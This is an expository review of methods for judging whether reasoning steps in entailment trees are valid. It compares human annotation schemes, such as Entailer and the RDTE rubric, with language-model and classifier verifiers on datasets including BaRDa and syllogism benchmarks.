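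RLET and SEER are also trained with rewards that depend on matching the gold tree. RLET receives a reward of 1 for a step whose premises match the aligned gold step and −1 for any other, so it receives the same penalty for a valid alternative as for an invalid step. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Logic at the Core*, instead base the reward on whether a step's premises entail its conclusion, which they determine from the logical relations between words and phrases. They report significant improvements over earlier systems on EntailmentBank.

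*From Sentences to Proof Trees* (Gupta, 2026) compared models trained on gold trees to write proofs with several ways of prompting language models. The best trained model beat every prompting method on several measures of structure and meaning. It may have learned to reason better, or only to reason more like EntailmentBank's annotators, and we cannot determine which by comparing its trees with theirs.

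## Asking people whether a step follows

The simplest way to check a step is to show someone the premises and the conclusion and ask whether the conclusion follows. This needs no gold tree, so a valid step can pass even if it differs from the annotators' version. However, people often disagree about whether a step follows.

### Crowdworkers' judgements

To train Entailer to recognise bad steps, Tafjord and colleagues collected judgements of 3,673 one-step arguments for wrong answers to EntailmentBank's questions. Three crowdworkers judged whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. When there was no majority, three more workers judged the argument. The researchers discarded the roughly 8% of arguments that still had no majority, which left 3,391.

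Under the instructions, workers imagine that someone has convinced them of the premises, then consider whether they would believe the conclusion. In one example, the premises are that dogs are animals and that animals can fly. The correct response is that the second premise is false but "dogs can fly" would follow.

Workers also knew that every argument led to a wrong answer, and they had to diagnose the fault. This may have made them stricter about the reasoning, or more lenient once they had found a false premise to blame.

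The form includes a question for cases in which the facts and the reasoning both look correct but the conclusion is false. Such cases cannot arise when the reasoning is deductively valid and the facts are strictly true, but they can arise here because the instructions tell workers to accept facts that are only *generally* true. One of the available diagnoses is that the facts are generally correct but do not hold in this situation. A worker could therefore accept the reasoning in the argument that strawberries have seeds inside them because fruits often do, and attribute the false conclusion to an exception. Tafjord and colleagues classed that argument as a reasoning error when they analysed Entailer's failures.

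### The Entailer user study

Tafjord and colleagues also had six annotators from their institute compare 100 pairs of explanations, each pair for the correct answer to a different OpenBookQA question. In each pair, one explanation was a one-step argument from Entailer, and the other came from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that supports its answers with free-form sentences. The annotators saw each pair in scrambled order and did not know that two systems had written them.

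For each explanation, the raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions: whether the conclusion clearly follows from the premises, whether the premises are all correct, whether they are all relevant, and whether the explanation does more than restate the conclusion. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and in 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

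Macaw is fairly easy to beat on the first question, because its sentences don't have to form an argument. Its explanation for why a penny could be an electrical conductor was only that metal is an electrical conductor. Entailer's explanation was that a penny is made of copper and that copper conducts electricity. The 70% is therefore more informative than the size of Entailer's lead.

Even that figure covers only one-step arguments for correct answers. Most of Entailer's full trees had more than one step, and every step has to follow. If each step independently had a 70% chance of following, every step in a three-step tree would follow only about a third of the time. Raters may also be more lenient about faulty steps when the answer is correct. For example, Entailer argued that plants are the source of tomatoes because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. The same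 reasoning would make chickens, one of the wrong answer choices, the source of tomatoes.

### Criteria from informal logic

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that a single yes-or-no question leaves annotators to set their own threshold between strict deduction and fallible common sense. They therefore wrote a detailed scoring guide and used it to build RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a dataset of decompositions. A decomposition is a set of premises proposed as sufficient to prove a statement. Annotators judge whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the statement in the context of the question.

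The guide draws on informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. In 1977, Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed three criteria for a good argument as an alternative to deductive validity:

- *Relevance*: the truth of the premise makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. That birds have wings is relevant to whether they can fly. That the Earth has oxygen is much less so, although birds do need to breathe.
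- *Acceptability*: the premise is worthy of acceptance, either because it is true or because both the arguer and the audience accept it in that context.
- *Sufficiency*: the premises supply all the grounds needed to make it reasonable to believe the conclusion.

Sufficiency presupposes the other two criteria and has no fixed standard. Blair later called it a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. These criteria therefore do not settle how much a step may leave unstated, so Weir and colleagues had to write their own rules for that.

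They also added a test for *redundancy*. A premise is redundant if removing it, while keeping the others, does not weaken the support for the conclusion. Suppose the premises are that Earth is an object, that planets are objects and that the Moon is an object, and the conclusion is that the Earth and the Moon are two objects. The premise about planets is on topic but redundant, because the other two are enough. An irrelevant premise, by contrast, contributes nothing even on its own. That definition is awkward to apply to premises that work only together, since "metals conduct electricity" shows nothing about armour until another premise connects armour with metal. For such cases, the guide includes a further test in which annotators ask whether any argument for the conclusion, however pedantic, would need the premise.

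### How a flaw limits the score

Annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 for truth, relevance and redundancy. On the redundancy scale, 5 means that the premise is completely new information, so a high score is good. They then give the whole argument a score from 1 to 5 for sufficiency. The guide has more than 30 conditions to check, and many of them cap this final score. These are some of the caps for science questions:

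| Flaw | Highest possible sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise restates the conclusion | 2 |
| The argument contains any logical error | 2 |
| The argument has at least two of these: a redundant premise, an untrue premise, an irrelevant premise, missing information | 2 |
| A premise scores 2 or less for truth or relevance | 3 |
| The argument omits something that a ten-year-old would not work out from the question | 3 |
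| A premise scores 3 or less for truth, relevance or redundancy | 4 |
| The argument omits something that a ten-year-old would work out | 4 |

If several caps apply, the lowest one limits the score. To get a yes-or-no label, Weir and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as entailment. An argument can therefore pass with a redundant third premise or a small gap that would not trouble an ordinary reader.

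Under the two rules about ten-year-olds, a step with a missing premise can still pass if a child of that age would supply the premise. Otherwise, it fails. EntailmentBank's annotators had a similar rule about what a young child would need to know, but they used it for writing trees rather than for scoring.

### The Grand Canyon argument

One question in the dataset asks which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The correct answer is erosion, and a language model proposed this argument for it:

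- Erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. (hypothesis)
  - Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
  - Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
  - The Grand Canyon is a landscape.

All three premises are true and on topic. The first two score 5 on every scale. The third scores 5 for truth and redundancy but only 3 for relevance, because removing it would make little difference. That 3 alone would limit the argument's score to 4, which is still a pass.

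The more serious flaw is that no premise connects erosion with the widening of this canyon. Replacing "erosion" with "deposition", one of the wrong answer choices, leaves the premises true, since deposition can also change a landscape, but makes the conclusion false. The missing link caps the score at 3. Together with the weak third premise, it lowers the cap to 2, and the argument fails.

The annotators explain this score by calling the third premise redundant, although its redundancy score is 5 and its low score is for relevance. The slip does not affect the result, since either flaw counts towards the pair, but it shows that annotators can struggle to distinguish these scales even when they wrote the guide.

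### Agreement among annotators

Four of the paper's authors annotated the dataset. They worked through several examples together to develop the conditions, and then two of them scored each argument independently. Weir and colleagues compared these annotators' agreement with the agreement in two earlier sets of labels, Entailer's and one covering about 24,000 steps that GPT-3 had written. BaRDa draws on the steps in both sets that annotators agreed on most.

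| Labels | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| RDTE | 79% | 0.53 |
| Entailer | 70% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 steps | 61% | 0.31 |

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each marked a random 90% of steps as valid, they would agree 82% of the time without reading any of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

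α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. RDTE's annotators disagreed on 21% of the arguments. If alpha refers to the same judgements, its value of 0.53 implies that chance would have produced disagreement on about 45%, since 1 − 0.21/0.45 ≈ 0.53. The RDTE annotators therefore disagreed a little under half as often as expected by chance, and the Entailer workers about two-thirds as often.

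The scoring guide may not be the only cause of the improvement. RDTE's annotators were researchers who had designed the task, while Entailer's were crowdworkers with much shorter instructions. The two sets of arguments also answered different questions and came from different models.

### Why most of the arguments failed

After the authors settled their disagreements by discussion, only 27% of roughly 1,000 arguments scored 4 or 5. At least one premise scored 3 or less for relevance in 49% of the arguments, and for redundancy in 36%.

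The share of invalid steps may be lower than 73%, because an argument can also fail when a premise is false or redundant, and neither fault prevents the conclusion from following. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, now old models, wrote the arguments as candidates for a search program to filter. Weir and colleagues deliberately included some that argue for wrong answers.

The dataset has two parts. For the 267 arguments about school science, annotators scored the truth of each premise, and no argument for a wrong answer passed. The other 775 arguments come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators did not score truth for these, because few people know facts such as an actor's year of birth. Some arguments for wrong answers therefore passed, which is correct for a test of validity alone.

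### Do annotators make mistakes or use different standards?

Weir and colleagues attribute the vast majority of their disagreements to human error, such as overlooking a condition or a flaw in the reasoning. If this is true of entailment judgements generally, clearer rules and a second look should resolve most disputes. But if people have different standards for what follows, detailed rules will produce agreement only by imposing one of them.

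The best evidence about annotation error comes from an experiment in which annotators reviewed their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, each of them saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

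The annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment and another contradiction, and both changed their minds. The other two had chosen "neither", because the text only says how low the price might be.

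Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Part of the second increase is automatic, because discarding unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. The first increase is stronger evidence of error, although some annotators may have conformed after seeing the others' explanations. Error therefore explains a good deal of the disagreement, but much remained after annotators corrected themselves. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs with conflicting earlier labels, so disagreement on ordinary steps may be lower.

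### Evidence for different standards

If disagreement were only noise, ratings would cluster around one value, and collecting more of them would make that value clearer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs. The raters moved a slider to show how likely they thought the second sentence was, given the first. The researchers adjusted for differences in how people used the slider and removed unreliable raters.

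They then held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several. The mixture generally predicted the held-back ratings better, so the extra curves were not just capturing noise. For about 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. Most pairs had a single cluster.

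A second cluster shows that the disagreement is reproducible, but not that both sides are right. Many people might make the same mistake, such as reversing an implication, and their answers would also form a cluster. This matters less to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who want models to predict the inferences people actually make, than to someone checking an explanation, who needs to know whether the step follows.

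Other researchers have looked for differences between individual annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the second round of the VariErr experiment. They modelled the probability that judge *k* accepts the label that annotator *i* gave to item *j*:

log odds of acceptance = overall level + annotator*ᵢ* + judge*ₖ* + item*ⱼ* + pair*ᵢₖ*

The standard deviation was 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.13 for annotators and 0.48 for judge-annotator pairings, a term that accounts for judges who tend to agree with particular annotators. Acceptance therefore depended at least as much on who was judging as on which sentences they saw. In this model, an average judge accepts a label for a typical item about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter accepts about 76%, and one standard deviation more lenient, about 97%.

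There were only four judges, so the estimate of how much judges differ is rough. The same four also prefer different labels. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that one judge chose "neither" most often and entailment least often. They also trained a classifier to recognise a judge from labels and explanations, and it was right 57% of the time with one example and 96% with the average of 50. The explanations also reflect personal writing habits, so the classifier's accuracy is only partly evidence about the judges' standards of inference.

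These results suggest that people apply different standards, but Chew and colleagues warn that the results do not prove this. Two judges may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, such as accepting an entailment whenever the sentences have many words in common. Some judges may also know more than others.

### Missing context and ambiguous sentences

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people also disagree because the sentences give too little information, so that each person fills in the details differently. If so, disagreement should fall with more context. They showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should spread the ratings out without creating a second cluster, and the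 evidence for a second cluster was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge 225 hypotheses, first against the caption of a photograph and later against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, with no clear change overall. The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed, so most of the disagreement does not seem to come from guessing. Where they split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was 4.67 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.39 where all five agreed.

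How much unstated content people accept also varies from item to item. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examines sentence pairs in which the second sentence adds a detail missing from the first. Of 100 annotators, 97 accepted "said the report" in one pair, 32 accepted "American" in another, and only 7 accepted "all year round" in a third. Sorting people into strict and lenient judges will not solve this problem of missing premises, because most of the same group would accept one detail and reject another.

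*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) instead emphasises ambiguity in the sentences. It proposes first checking whether a pair is ambiguous and, if so, writing out each plausible interpretation before judging the inference. This would have helped with the bean-plant explanation, which works better if it is read as saying that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Two annotators who disagreed about that step might have been applying the same standard to different readings of the premises.

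### What a strict scoring guide measures

Detailed rules can greatly increase agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 posts for hate speech. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal opinions, 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition.

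Unlike the comparison between RDTE and earlier datasets, this experiment isolates the effect of the instructions. Röttger and colleagues describe detailed guidelines as a way to make annotators apply one specified belief in place of their own. Guidelines can do this whether or not the belief is a good one, and Röttger and colleagues do not conclude that the group with detailed guidelines found the true labels.

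The same question arises for RDTE. Weir and colleagues' worked examples, which they use to instruct language models, include several arguments that a suit of armour conducts electricity. Their scores differ from what a test of deductive validity would give:

| Premises | RDTE score | Deductively valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Armour is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | 5 | No, because it needs the premise that things made of conducting materials conduct |
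| Armour is made of iron; iron is a metal; metal conducts electricity | 4 | No, for the same reason |
| Armour is an object; objects conduct electricity; armour is an object made of metal | 3 | Yes, if "objects" means all objects |
| Metal conducts electricity; a suit of armour conducts electricity | 2 | Yes, because the second premise is the conclusion |

The two arguments that pass are not deductively valid, while the two that fail are valid. The low scores are reasonable for explanations, since one argument rests on a false premise and the other assumes what it should show, but these scores don't measure whether the conclusion follows. The guide's rules would cap the third argument at 2, because it has both an untrue premise and a redundant one, so the rules are hard to apply consistently even in the worked examples.

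RDTE's sufficiency score is therefore best understood as a measure of overall argument quality, which includes validity. It is stricter than textual entailment about false, repeated and irrelevant premises, but allows small gaps that a deductive standard would not. A researcher who wants to know only whether steps follow would do better to score validity separately, as the crowdworkers did for Entailer, and keep the guide's detailed questions about missing information.

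Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trace this choice to an early dispute about textual entailment. Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge readers could use. Christopher Manning replied that the task should be natural for untrained annotators and should reflect the inferences people make in practice. A precise definition may be impractical to apply, but the task may be poorly defined without one. For entailment trees, the case for precision is stronger, because a tree is supposed to let readers find bad steps, and to do that they need to know what counts as one.

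RDTE does not yet show that people in general can apply its definition, because the researchers who wrote the definition were also the annotators. They had agreed on difficult cases in advance and knew what each rule was for. A better test would randomly assign outside annotators to judge the same steps with either the guide or a simple yes-or-no question. If the guide produced more agreement, the rules would more likely be the reason. The researchers would also need to include steps whose validity they had established independently, because annotators who follow the same rules can agree on the wrong answer.

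## Asking a model whether a step follows

Weir and colleagues point out that a program searching for a tree may check hundreds of steps for a single question. People cannot keep up, so researchers use a verifier, a model that scores a step's validity from its premises and conclusion. Its scores are useful only if they agree with careful human judgements. Verifiers' best-documented weakness is that they tend to accept an invalid step when every sentence in it is true, and the sentences in a tree for a correct answer usually are true.

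### Two kinds of verifier

Some verifiers are classifiers, which researchers make by training an existing language model further on labelled steps so that it gives valid steps high scores. Entailer's step score comes from this kind of training. A classifier can be small and fast, but it learns whatever standard its labels follow, including any mistakes in them. It also needs examples of invalid steps, which EntailmentBank does not supply.

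The alternative is to ask a general language model to judge the step, using plain-language instructions and often a few worked examples. Changing the standard then takes only a new prompt. But large models cost more per step, and Weir and colleagues found GPT-4 too slow and expensive to filter steps during a search.

A small classifier can match a large model when an answer stays close to the wording of its evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared the two on whole answers rather than single steps. The classifier, which compared each claim with evidence from the source text, found 92.7% of the errors and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than a language model, which found 91.5%. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, the classifier's average accuracy on good and bad items was 52.2%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that a small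 classifier would work well on a step that only replaces "steel" with "metal", but less well on one whose conclusion is in entirely new words.

### Why precision counts for more than recall

For a verifier, precision is the share of the steps it accepts that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid steps that it accepts. The F1 score gives the two equal weight, but Weir and colleagues use the F0.5 score, which favours precision:

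F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A verifier with 80% precision and 40% recall has the same F1 score (53%) as one with 40% precision and 80% recall, but their F0.5 scores are 67% and 44%, respectively.

Weir and colleagues favour precision because an invalid step that gets past the verifier can spoil the tree or send the search down a useless branch. Rejecting a valid step does less harm, because the system usually has other candidates. The argument is weaker for someone checking a finished tree, since there are no other candidates and wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting a good explanation.

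Precision also depends on the share of steps that are valid. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones. Its precision is 87% if 60% of the steps are valid, as in BaRDa, but only 62% if 27% are valid, as in RDTE. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

### BaRDa and the pull of true sentences

Clark and colleagues designed BaRDa to separate knowing facts from recognising valid inferences. Its 3,000 steps contain 9,000 statements, about a quarter of them false, and the steps fall into four groups. GPT-4 saw ten worked examples and then answered yes or no to whether each conclusion followed:

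| Statements | Step | Example | Steps | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armour is made of metal; metal conducts electricity; so armour conducts electricity | 1,178 | 92.1% |
| All true | Invalid | Armour is made of metal; metal conducts heat; so armour conducts electricity | 541 | 42.1% |
| At least one false | Valid | Armour is made of wood; wood conducts electricity; so armour conducts electricity | 609 | 75.2% |
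| At least one false | Invalid | Armour is made of wood; wood conducts heat; so armour conducts electricity | 672 | 90.0% |

GPT-4 was right about 79.2% of the steps overall. A verifier that accepted every step would have scored 60%, and the smallest model Clark and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, did little better, at 63.1%. All four models they tested did worst on invalid steps with true statements. These steps make up 18% of the dataset but account for half of GPT-4's mistakes.

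GPT-4 accepted 58% of the invalid steps when all the statements were true, but only 10% when at least one was false. If its answers had depended only on whether the conclusion followed, the two rates should have been similar.

GPT-4 may have filled in missing premises, which could explain some of this. When all the statements are true, a reader can usually think of a true premise that would connect them. But this cannot explain GPT-4's mistakes on valid steps. It rejected 8% of these when the statements were true and 25% when at least one was false, although the instructions asked only what would follow if the premises were true. GPT-4 seems to have judged validity partly by whether the statements were true.

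BaRDa's groups come from different sources, so comparing them is not a clean experiment. Most of the valid steps with true statements come from GPT-3 or from EntailmentBank, where Clark and colleagues assumed that every step was valid. Many of the steps with false statements are Entailer's arguments for wrong answers, whose faults may be easier to spot. BaRDa also favours steps on which crowdworkers agreed. This makes its labels more reliable, but models may score higher on it than they would on ordinary steps, which are more often borderline.

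### The same confusion in syllogisms

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments that relate three terms using words such as "all", "some" and "no". The syllogisms cover 64 logical forms, each with both true and false conclusions. For example, "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a true conclusion.

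These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first:

| Syllogism | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as how much more accurate a model is, on average, when the conclusion's truth matches the correct verdict than when it doesn't. For immediate answers, this is the mean of 100 − 60.9 and 98.0 − 67.5, or about 35 points. When the model reasoned before answering, the effect fell to just under 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, it fell from 21 points to about one.

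The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid" to get a direction representing validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated judgements had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction to the activations could change the model's verdict from "invalid" to "valid".

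This is good evidence that the models represent truth and validity in overlapping ways. But the overlap does not make the mistake inevitable. When the models reasoned first, the content effect was small even though the similarity stayed above 0.5. So a verifier that has to answer in one word is more likely to make this mistake than one that reasons before it answers.

### Results from newer models

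BaRDa's scores are out of date, and newer models handle this kind of conflict much better, at least in syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Six were right more than 95% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 99.6% accuracy, with 100% precision and 99.1% recall. In the top four models, accuracy was less than two percentage points higher when believability matched validity than when the two conflicted.

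Weaker models showed gaps of up to 46.9 points, but these figures are unreliable measures of bias. Poddar and colleagues made some of their syllogisms from invented words such as "blargs" and counted the conclusions as unbelievable, which brought the unbelievable group to 122 of the 160. By their totals, a model that rejected every syllogism, whatever its content, would be right in 64 of the 82 cases where believability and validity agree and in 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a gap of 52 points. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so a general tendency to reject could account for most of its gap.

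A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, avoids this problem. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its 960 syllogisms are balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule, in which *CE* is the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + *CE*))

A system keeps its full accuracy score only if believability makes no difference to its verdicts.

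Syllogisms are easier to judge than the steps of an entailment tree in one respect. Their validity depends only on their form, so nobody has to decide which unstated premises a reader may supply. Near-perfect scores show that the best models can set belief aside when the standard is strict, but the models may still disagree with people about armour and electricity, where the standard is looser.

### Scores on RDTE

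RDTE tests agreement with a demanding human standard, its annotators' detailed scoring guide. Weir and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same guide, or rubric, with and without worked examples, and compared them with several classifiers. No verifier reached an F0.5 score of 70 in either domain:

| Verifier | Science: precision / recall | Science: F0.5 | Wikipedia: precision / recall | Wikipedia: F0.5 |
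|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rubric and examples | 55 / 90 | 59 | 49 / 74 | 53 |
| GPT-4, rubric only | 59 / 57 | 58 | 47 / 60 | 49 |
| GPT-4, BaRDa's instructions | 40 / 72 | 44 | 43 / 95 | 48 |
| ChatGPT, rubric and examples | 31 / 97 | 36 | 30 / 95 | 35 |
| Entailer | 45 / 68 | 48 | 33 / 90 | 38 |
| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 / 57 | 66 | 56 / 56 | 56 |

These results are for models from 2023 and earlier. With 27% of arguments passing, a verifier that accepted everything would have an F0.5 score of about 32, so ChatGPT's scores of 36 and 35 mean the rubric barely helped it. GPT-4 was also too generous. Human scores of 4 and 5 count as a pass, but GPT-4 did better when only its 5s counted, even though its prompt described it as rarely giving a 5.

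RoBERTa, the smallest kind of model in the comparison, scored highest and outperformed GPT-4 in both domains. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the rubric to about 24,000 arguments in each domain, then trained RoBERTa on these labels. Training a small model to imitate a large one in this way is called knowledge distillation.

That seems impossible if the model learned the rubric only from GPT-4's labels. One possible explanation is that some of GPT-4's mistakes are random, and a model trained on thousands of labels learns the general pattern without copying each mistake. This would not correct mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently. The comparison is also imprecise, because the science set has only 267 arguments, perhaps 70 of them good.

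The ranking also depends on the choice of score. The small classifier accepts fewer bad arguments than GPT-4 with examples, but rejects many more good ones. If precision and recall counted equally, GPT-4 would lead by 68 to 62 in science and by 59 to 56 on the Wikipedia questions. The classifier is a better filter than GPT-4 for a system with plenty of candidates, but not for someone who wants to avoid rejecting good steps.

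A verifier that judges validity well can still score low on RDTE, since the rubric also penalises other faults. When Weir and colleagues ran GPT-4 on BaRDa with the RDTE rubric and examples, it accepted only 46% of the valid steps, at a precision of 92%. With the simpler instructions written for BaRDa, it accepted 85%, at a precision of 82%. Because instructions can change a model's strictness this much, a verifier's score means little unless its instructions match the standard used to label the steps.

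### One question, answered true or false

Later researchers have often asked models much simpler questions. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4.1-mini the premises and conclusion of a step and asked whether the premises entail the conclusion, allowing only "true" or "false" as an answer. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the step was atomic, meaning that it applies only one rule of inference.

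Zhou and colleagues checked 200 steps by hand and found GPT-4.1-mini more than 98% accurate on both questions, much better than GPT-4's results on BaRDa. But the conditions were favourable, because the steps come from logic problems in which a conclusion either follows or does not. The largest of the four problem sets also uses meaningless facts, such as "This wormhole shines chemoimmunology", so what a model has learned about the world cannot mislead it. The overall accuracy also does not show how many of the invalid steps the model caught, which matters if most of the 200 were valid.

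### A panel of three models

In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions of 70 scientific articles as trees, with each step labelled as deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction. Three models then voted yes or no on whether each step's conclusion followed from its premises, given the type of inference. The main text names o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the panel, but the appendix lists GPT-4o in place of Claude. A tie, which can occur only if one model fails to answer, counts in favour of the step.

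Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

of cases, or about 90%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 80% of the time.

Li and colleagues compared the votes with human labels on a sample drawn evenly from the three types of inference and from unanimous and split decisions. The panel was right more than 88% of the time and did better than any single member, so the members must have made somewhat different mistakes. The split votes in the sample are probably harder cases, so the panel may do better on ordinary steps. "Right" also has a looser meaning here than in BaRDa, because an abductive step can pass without its premises entailing its conclusion.

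### Checking support without a reference

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, give the language model a narrower job. They use it to label possible connections between sentences, and a conventional program decides which sentences have support:

1. The program splits a written answer into segments.
2. For each segment, it forms small sets of earlier segments that might support it.
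3. A language model labels each connection as entailment, weaker support, no clear relation or contradiction.
4. The program discards weak and redundant connections, then works backwards from each segment. A segment has support if at least one set of premises supports it and every premise in that set has support too, all the way back to the facts given with the question.

The method doesn't need a reference answer. Kohli and colleagues tested it on 100 mathematics problems and on 40 real medical cases for which a small language model had recommended the next step in treatment. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of the medical answers. The researchers compared the method with language models that judged each segment directly.

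The direct verdicts were far too lenient on the medical answers. Across eight models, they rejected between 4% and 43% of the segments that the physicians considered unsound. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column gives the precision calculated from 160 sound segments and 145 unsound ones, counts that fit the published rates.

| Verifier | Sound segments accepted | Unsound segments rejected | Precision |
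|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.0% | 40.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 81.9% | 43.4% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 95.0% | 20.7% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, support graph | 52.5% | 64.1% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 95.6% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, support graph | 59.4% | 51.0% | 57% |

The support graph scores slightly higher than direct verdicts on a measure that rewards a balance between the two kinds of accuracy, and Kohli and colleagues conclude from this that the graph is more reliable. Its best score is 0.577, compared with 0.568 for GPT-5.4-mini's direct verdicts and 0.5 for random guessing. In the table, the graph improves the precision of the weaker models by about five points but rejects nearly half of the sound segments. Claude's direct verdicts have the same precision as the best graph and accept far more of the sound segments. On the mathematics problems,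 the graph helped two of the four models that the researchers tried both ways and made the other two slightly worse.

The comparison also puts the graph at a slight disadvantage. The physicians judged whether each segment was correct and clinically appropriate, and partly true or inconclusive segments counted as unsound. The graph does not check truth, so it can accept claims that follow from a false one. It also rejects true general facts that the answer states without support, which may be why it rejects so many sound segments. Applying the method to an entailment tree would require treating the leaves as given. Otherwise, a leaf such as "metals conduct electricity" would be rejected for lack of premises.

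### Does a verifier share the writer's errors?

Language models now write most of the steps that verifiers check, and the model that writes a step and the model that checks it have often been trained on much the same text. If a model links "conducts heat" with "conducts electricity" when it writes a step, a similar model may accept the link when it checks the step. The usual reply is that checking a step is easier than writing a tree, because the writer has to find the relevant facts, choose the intermediate conclusions and get every inference right, while the checker only has to compare a few sentences.

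Zhou and colleagues' results seem to support this reply, but comparing single steps with whole chains exaggerates the difference. GPT-4.1-mini judged single steps with over 98% accuracy, while only 7.6% of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning and 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's had no invalid step. If a chain has ten steps and each is valid 80% of the time, the whole chain will be valid only 11% of the time. Checking still looks easier than writing on this estimate, with over 98% of judgments correct and roughly 80% of written steps valid.

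RDTE provides evidence from less artificial material. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote its arguments, and most were bad, though some had to argue for wrong answers. Given the rubric and examples, GPT-4 rejected roughly 70% of the bad arguments, assuming that each domain has the overall share of good ones. So it could recognise many faults in arguments that it or ChatGPT had written, but about half of the arguments it accepted were still bad.

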